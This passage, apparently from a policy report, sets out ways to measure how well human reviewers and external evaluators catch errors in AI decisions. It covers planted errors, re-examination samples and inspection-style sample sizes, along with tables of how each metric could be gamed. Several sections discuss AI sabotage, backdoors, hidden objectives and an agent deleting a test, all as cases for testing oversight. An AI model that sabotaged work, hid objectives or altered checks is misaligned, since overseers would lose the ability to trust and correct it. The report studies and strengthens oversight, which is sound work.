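"In time" means before the decision took effect or before a deadline fixed in advance. Someone outside the reviewed organisation should judge whether it acted, and should count partial action separately. Repeated findings should count once, with a note of how often the reviewer repeated them. The share is also worth calculating for serious findings alone, because a company that carries out all 80 minor recommendations and none of the 20 serious ones still has a share of 80%.

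The second measure is the time from error to correction. As in the Medicare table, it is divided into the time to discover the error, the time to tell whoever can fix it, and the time to fix it. Better monitoring can shorten the first, a duty to notify can shorten the second, and more repair staff can shorten the third. Errors that remain uncorrected should count as still open, as with refused requests for information.

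It helps to time the correction of an affected case separately from the repair of the fault in the AI system that caused it. Suppose a fault wrongs five benefit claimants a day and lasts 88 days, including 54 before anyone discovers it, so that it affects 440 people. Paying back the first claimant within a week does nothing for the other 439 unless somebody also repairs the system. Discovering the fault after 10 days instead of 54 would spare 220 of them, if the repair took just as long.

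The third is the accuracy of overrides, which takes less work to measure than the detection rate because the organisation already knows which cases to check. In the running example, it has to compare only 120 overrides with a reference judgement. If 60 were right, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 41% to 59%. That is enough to show that overrides help when an error does ten times as much harm as a false flag, but not whether they help when the two are equally harmful. If there are more than two possible outcomes, an override should count as right only if the final decision was right, since a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another.

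Identifying the best reviewers takes far more data. If ten reviewers share the 120 overrides and one is right in 6 of 12, that reviewer's true accuracy could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. An organisation that wants to give more discretion to reviewers like the successful bail judges would need to combine several years of records, then check that the reviewers who appear best also do well on new cases.

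Some overrides also prevent anyone from observing whether they were right. When a judge jails a defendant, for example, no one can see what the defendant would have done if released. For low-stakes decisions, an organisation could let the AI's original answer stand in a small random share of overridden cases and see what happens. With bail, that would mean jailing or releasing people against a judge's decision, so researchers have to estimate the missing outcomes instead.

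## Putting the measures together

An organisation that judges its reviewers by one measure can easily overestimate how well they catch errors. Reviewers may catch most planted errors because those errors are obvious, or get nearly every override right because they object only to glaring mistakes. Scoring well by accident or by cheating is much harder on two measures with different weaknesses.

### A programme for a benefits system

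Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI to decide 10,000 benefit claims a month, and reviewers check every decision before it takes effect. As in the running example, 200 decisions a month are wrong and the reviewers catch 60. Over a year they catch 720 errors and miss 1,680, but the agency doesn't know how many they miss.

The agency first writes down what counts as an error and who supplies the reference judgement, and it starts keeping each file as the reviewer saw it. It gives the measuring to an internal audit office that does not report to the reviewers' manager. Each year the office

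- re-examines 1,600 random decisions that the reviewers passed;
- plants 200 errors, along with 200 drafts that experts have confirmed are right;
- checks 300 random overrides.

The first two tasks give separate estimates of the detection rate. With samples of this size, each should usually come within about ten percentage points of the true 30%. If reviewers instead catch 140 of the planted errors, or 70%, while re-examination gives 29%, the planted errors are probably too easy or reviewers have learned to recognise them, and the agency should trust the re-examination. If re-examination gives the much higher figure, the second checker might be missing errors too.

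The other measures in this table take fewer resources and help explain a low detection rate. For each measure, the last column lists a second one that should reveal any gaming of the first.

| Measure | What it shows | Data needed | How often, and who computes it | How someone could game it | What would expose the gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of planted errors | Share of known errors that reviewers catch | Altered drafts | All year; audit office | Plant only easy errors | Re-examination finds far more misses than expected |
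| False-flag rate | Share of sound decisions that reviewers reject | Drafts that experts have confirmed | All year; audit office | Approve everything | Detection of planted errors falls |
| Re-examination | Real errors that reviewers missed | Random passed decisions, with full records | Monthly sample, yearly result; audit office | Choose a lenient second checker | The checker misses errors planted in the sample |
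| Overlap between two reviewers | A minimum for the number of errors | Two separate reviews of the same cases | Yearly; audit office | Let the two compare notes | Their catches of planted errors overlap too much |
| Accuracy of overrides | Whether reviewers' changes improve decisions | Random overrides | Quarterly; audit office | Override only glaring errors | Re-examination finds more misses |
| Approval gap between strong and weak cases | Whether approval depends on quality | Verdicts, and a quality score that reviewers can't see | Quarterly; audit office | Leak the score to reviewers | Reviewers miss planted errors in high-scoring cases |
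| Implied reading speed | Whether reviewers had time to read the file | Time stamps and word counts | Quarterly, by team; audit office | Leave files open | Detection of planted errors stays low |
| Gain from the full record | Errors that the usual file hides | The same cases, judged from the usual file and the full record | Yearly; outside researchers | Allow more time than reviewers get at work | Review times at work |
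| Successful appeals | Misses that claimants find | Appeal results | Monthly; appeal body | Make it harder to appeal | Re-examination finds more wrong decisions that nobody appealed |
| Time to correction | How long errors do harm | Dates of error, discovery, notice and repair | Monthly; audit office | Start the clock at discovery | Re-examination finds older cases with the same fault |

The audit office is still part of the agency and may not want to embarrass it. An outside auditor should therefore choose some of the re-examined cases itself, perhaps a tenth, and examine them again.

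### A programme for an external review body

An evaluator that reviews AI companies' safety claims might complete four reviews a year, far too few to show whether payment or the fear of dismissal affects its findings. Answering that question requires pooling the records of many evaluators, which a regulator could do by keeping the register of commissioned reviews.

One evaluator's detection rate is easier to measure, because each review can contain several planted faults. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) mentions research in which one team gives a language model a hidden objective and another tries to detect it. A third party could do something similar with a copy of a company's system, and could also hide sabotaged experiments in the logs. The company should not choose the faults, because it could pick easy ones to make an evaluator it likes look good. If the third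 party hides five faults in each of four reviews a year and the evaluator finds 14 of the 20, its detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 85%. This estimate is imprecise, but it would distinguish a competent evaluator from one that finds almost nothing.

| Measure | What it shows | Data needed | How often, and who computes it | How someone could game it | What would expose the gaming |
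|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of planted faults | Share of hidden faults that the evaluator finds | Faults that a third party has hidden | Every review; third party | Tell the evaluator what to look for | Detection drops on a fresh set of faults |
| Payer ratio | Whether payment affects findings | Findings and payer for every review | Yearly; register keeper | Pay through an intermediary | The retention gap stays wide |
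| Retention gap | Whether adverse findings cost evaluators work | Verdicts and renewals | Yearly; register keeper | Renew the contract but cut access | Timely access falls |
| Bunching at a threshold | Whether results cluster just inside a limit | Numerical results | Yearly; register keeper | Report a verdict without the number | Repeat tests by another evaluator |
| Freedom to publish | Whether companies can suppress findings | Contract terms | Every contract; register keeper | Leave awkward reviews off the register | Evaluators' accounts show income from unlisted reviews |
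| Timely access | Whether companies answer before they decide | Log of requests | Every review; evaluator | Discourage requests | The evaluator has to leave more safety claims undetermined |
| Independent evidence share | Whether the company selected the evidence | Source of each finding | Every review; evaluator | Offer a "random" sample of filtered logs | Faults planted in the full logs never turn up in samples |
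| Coverage of monitoring | Share of errors that the company's monitors could see | List of all activity, and a sample of the unmonitored part | Twice a year; evaluator | Declare internal use out of scope | Incident reports come from outside the scope |
| Share of findings acted on | Whether review changes anything | Findings and later changes | Twice a year; evaluator | Carry out only the easy recommendations | The share for serious findings alone |

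### How many cases to check

A sample of 1,600 decisions spread over a year is good for estimating a detection rate but slow to reveal a sudden fault, such as one introduced by a software update. To discover such a fault, the agency only has to find one error rather than count the errors.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have the same problem. They verify that the nuclear material a plant has declared is still there, but they can't measure every container. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the agency judges a sample size by its detection probability, which is the chance of finding at least one defective item when enough items are defective to account for a significant quantity of material.

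The formula comes from a short argument. Suppose d of N items are bad and an inspector checks n at random. Any one bad item stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all d stay out with a probability of about (1 − n/N)ᵈ. The inspector picks β, the largest acceptable chance of missing them all, and solves for n:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

With 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and a β of 5%, n is about 139, or 140 after rounding up. If the 140 checks turn up no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than 20 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong, but it cannot conclude that none are. The international standard for sampling plant shipments, reproduced by the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), likewise states that no sample can prove pests are absent.

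The number of checks rises steeply as errors become rarer:

| Wrong decisions among 1,000 | Checks needed if the checker recognises every error | If the checker recognises half | If the checker recognises 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 60 | 99 |
| 50 | 59 | 117 | 194 |
| 20 | 140 | 279 | 464 |
| 10 | 259 | 518 | 863 |
| 5 | 451 | 902 | 1,000 is not enough |
| 1 | 950 | 1,000 is not enough | 1,000 is not enough |

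Batch size matters much less than the error rate. With 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, still 2%, the agency needs only 149 checks, but with 20 errors it needs 1,392.

The first column of results assumes that the checker recognises every error in the sample. The IAEA manual that gives the formula assumes that inspectors always notice a discrepancy above a set size and never notice a smaller one. That is reasonable for a container that holds less than half its recorded weight. It is a poor assumption for a benefits decision that overlooks a document. If the checker recognises only a share r of the errors, the formula becomes

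n = N(1 − β^(1/d)) ÷ r

If an agency planned 140 checks but its checker recognised only 30% of errors, it would miss all 20 wrong decisions 42% of the time, not 5%. The approximation in the original formula hardly matters by comparison. Krieger and Burr found that an exact calculation never saves more than three checks in the cases relevant to nuclear inspection.

Inspectors in other fields treat recognition as a separate quantity. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, a paper on training nuclear inspectors, distinguishes the probability of selecting a bad item from the probability of identifying it. According to NAPPO, the plant-health standard lists "efficacy of detection" alongside sample size and confidence level. For AI decisions, planting errors in the second checker's sample gives an estimate of r.

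Detection probability is also useful after an inspection. *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the measure of effectiveness for both planning and evaluation. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* presents a simulation that IAEA and American laboratory researchers built to estimate what inspections achieve with realistic measurement errors. Suppose the benefits agency planned 140 checks, but staff completed only 90 and recognised 70% of errors. Its chance of finding at least one of 20 wrong decisions was then 73%, and it should report that figure instead of the planned 95%.

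### Sampling when someone may be hiding errors

The IAEA plans for a thief who knows the rules, which makes its method useful to an evaluator who suspects that a company is hiding incidents. Its manual starts from the amount of material whose loss inspectors want to detect. In one example, that amount is 1,500 kg, and a uranium plant has 12,000 items of 20 kg each. A thief would have to empty 75 of them, so the inspectors check 470. The same plant also has 47,760 items of 5 kg each. A thief would have to empty 300 of those, and 475 checks are enough.

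The benefits agency could use money in the same way. If it wants to detect $200,000 in wrongful refusals among 1,000 claims, it needs 140 checks when each claim is worth $10,000 but only 15 when each is worth $1,000. Measuring by money would neglect small payments to people who may badly need them, so the agency might prefer to count people instead.

A thief could also spread the theft over several groups of items, so that no group loses the full 1,500 kg. This barely helps if the inspectors choose each group's sample size as though the whole amount might be missing from that group. A thief who takes half from each of two groups has about a 22% chance of escaping detection in each, but only a 5% chance in both. Likewise, an evaluator who samples each of a company's product teams separately doesn't need to guess how hidden incidents are spread among them.

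The thief's remaining option is to take a little from many items, which inspectors counter with more precise methods. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes checks that progress from looking for missing items, to weighing and radiation measurements with an uncertainty of 1–10%, to laboratory analysis with an uncertainty of 0.1–1%. In the manual's example, a thief who took a fifth of each item would need to take from 375 items, so 96 checks would be enough if the instrument could detect a missing fifth. A benefits agency could similarly check many files quickly for gross mistakes and fully reinvestigate a few. The full investigations might show that the AI underpays a whole class of claimants by a small amount, which no quick check would reveal.

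### What regulators and researchers propose

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains no test that would reveal whether the agency's reviewers caught only 5% of errors. Several other documents are more detailed. *Human review* is part of the audit guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which discusses the Ofqual grades, recommends ways to check that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, some of them about oversight, for AI companies that automate their own research.

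| Proposal | What the organisation would record | Would it reveal a 5% detection rate? |
|---|---|---|
| ICO's main expectations | The AI's error rate, overrides and reasons, training, caseloads | No |
| EDPS's audits | How far operators depend on the system, usability, training, workplace culture | Not by themselves |
| EDPS's example of planted threats | Which planted threats operators catch | Yes, for the kinds planted |
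| Checklists based on Article 14 | Warnings, training, a stop button | No |
| Experiments on overseers | Which bad outputs overseers detect and correct | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues' staged sabotage | Share of sabotage attempts that the company's oversight catches | Yes, for sabotage |
| Chan and colleagues' defect records | Defects by level of review, and when staff found them | Yes, if later checks are thorough |
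| Chan and colleagues' time and permission records | Hours spent on oversight, and what AI may do without approval | No |

The ICO asks for much of what a measurement programme needs, including a sampling method, a sample size, a target accuracy and a tolerable error rate, but only for testing the AI, not its reviewers. Its guidance has no closer equivalent to a planted-error test than "mystery shopping", which is only an option to consider. As the ICO describes it, the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information if the reviewer disagrees with the AI. That would test whether reviewers stand by an objection, but most misses happen when reviewers don't object at all, which it would not test.

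The EDPS recommends regular external audits and gives the example of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. As the EDPS says, this raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement was, but an approval rate alone can't answer them. The EDPS also suggests sampling decisions to look for errors, with more checks where risk is high or confidence is low. Sampling decisions that reviewers have approved would show whether their detection rate is low. The EDPS calls for standard metrics of oversight performance but does not define any.

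Langer, Lazar and Baum's sample checklist covers whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. An agency whose reviewers approve everything could still meet all three requirements. The alternative is to test overseers by having them monitor an AI for a set period and recording whether they detect and correct bad outputs. Langer and colleagues point out that this requires expertise in running experiments on people, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff.

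One proposal is to add an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result, but this could miss reviewers who clearly pass the checklist and still catch almost nothing. It would be better to give every team a small test that includes both planted errors and sound cases. With 30 planted errors and a pass mark of 15, a team that catches 30% of errors would fail about 98% of the time, and a team that catches 70% would fail less than 1% of the time. Teams that fail could then do the larger experiment.

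Standards could require such a test. When Langer and colleagues wrote, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were working on a trustworthiness framework, and the international bodies ISO and IEC had a committee draft on human oversight, ISO/IEC CD 42105. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on four uses of AI. For a hiring system, they found that two overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. Finding this before launch is useful, but a well-documented arrangement can still miss most errors.

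Chan and colleagues come closest to measuring detection directly. In their staged-sabotage test, a company instructs an AI to insert a backdoor or manipulate results in a sealed copy of its research environment, then counts how often its oversight catches the attempt. For their defect records, a company would track a random sample of AI-written code and analyses, recording what kind of review each item received and when anyone found a fault. Comparing defect rates between levels of review could mislead, because companies probably review the riskiest work most closely. Randomly assigning work to levels of review would solve this.

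Chan and colleagues think the easiest metrics to start with are AI's role in high-stakes decisions, researchers' time and lists of AI permissions. None of these would reveal a low detection rate. Of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies, they think the defect records would take the most effort. A company that starts where they suggest could therefore go some time without learning anything about whether its reviewers catch errors.

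### What the programme costs

Each review in the running example costs $3, so the agency spends $360,000 a year on reviewing. At the same hourly rate, an hour-long second check costs $40, and a planted error that takes two hours to prepare costs $80. The yearly programme then costs $100,000:

| Task | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Re-examined decisions | 1,600 | $64,000 |
| Planted errors | 200 | $16,000 |
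| Confirmed sound drafts | 200 | $8,000 |
| Checked overrides | 300 | $12,000 |

That is 28% on top of the cost of review. If an uncorrected error costs $1,000, the programme pays for itself once it leads the agency to correct 100 more errors a year, or 6% of those it now misses. This ignores the cost of the improvements and any extra false flags. If an error costs only $100, the agency would have to correct 1,000 more, or 60% of those it now misses, which is unlikely. So the objection to the full programme is right for low-stakes decisions. The 30-error test, with 30 sound drafts, would cost $3,600.

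Small organisations may be unable to afford the expertise these measures require. A regulator or trade association could prepare test cases for many of them and replace the cases regularly so that reviewers don't learn them. Langer and colleagues report that experts at a 2025 seminar planned a software toolkit to make oversight testable, which would also help these organisations.

### Surveillance of staff

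Some measures require recording what individual employees do. Chan and colleagues' time metric would use software to categorise the activities on a researcher's screen, which they acknowledge could raise privacy concerns.

The most informative measures don't need this kind of surveillance. Re-examination and planted errors use the reviewer's verdict, which the agency records anyway. The agency also usually gains little from scoring individuals, because ten reviewers who share 200 planted errors get only 20 each, so it should report results by team.

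Team results could hide one person who approves everything. The ICO expects organisations to be able to re-review decisions if there is "one rogue human reviewer". The audit office can keep individual results confidential and act only on extreme ones. A reviewer who normally catches 30% of errors has less than a 0.1% chance of missing 20 out of 20, so catching none would justify a closer look. Even then, the EDPS advises against stopping at blaming the individual. The reviewer may have had too many cases or a broken display, and replacing the person would fix neither problem.

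### Targets that distort behaviour

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy. A count of completed reviews would have looked excellent without showing whether staff had checked the notices properly.

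Targets for overrides can also do harm. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. A minimum override rate would have created the opposite incentive. An adviser who had to override 2% of decisions could have met the target by choosing cases at random.

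An agency can reduce these problems by setting targets in pairs, such as a detection rate and a false-flag rate, and setting none for the random re-examination. Suppose detection of planted errors rises from 30% to 60% after managers begin rewarding it. If re-examination still gives a detection rate of about 30%, reviewers have probably got better only at spotting planted errors. This protection disappears if the same managers also control the re-examination, so the agency needs the outside auditor. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can also reward rapid acceptance of an AI's output. A measurement programme will not make up for an incentive to approve quickly.

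### Outputs that experts cannot judge

All these measures need some way to tell correct outputs from errors. In a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called monitoring a machine that does the job better than its operator "an impossible task". The problem is worse when even the best available experts can't evaluate an AI's research or code. Chan and colleagues note that reasonable people may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and that defects may be discovered only long after publication.

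Planted errors partly avoid the problem, because whoever planted an error knows it is there even if no expert could have found it unaided. In a staged-sabotage test, for example, the company knows it told the AI to insert a backdoor. Some real errors also become clear later, when a prediction fails or a program crashes. Reviewers can also check simpler facts about an agent's conduct, such as whether it deleted a test, without understanding its results.

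The real errors of a system that outperforms experts may be subtler than any that people think to plant, so the detection rate for planted errors is more likely to overstate than understate the rate for real ones. A company whose reviewers catch only 20% of planted sabotage has learned that its oversight is weak, but even if they caught 95%, it wouldn't know how well they would catch sabotage that no human would have devised.

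Relying on AI may also erode the expertise needed to oversee it, as Gaube and colleagues warn. An organisation can check for this by giving some of the same planted errors every few years to second checkers who have not seen them before. It can also have some staff keep working without the AI. Where nobody can plant realistic errors or supply a reference judgement, the organisation should report the detection rate as unknown and restrict what the system can do in ways that don't depend on a reviewer stopping it.
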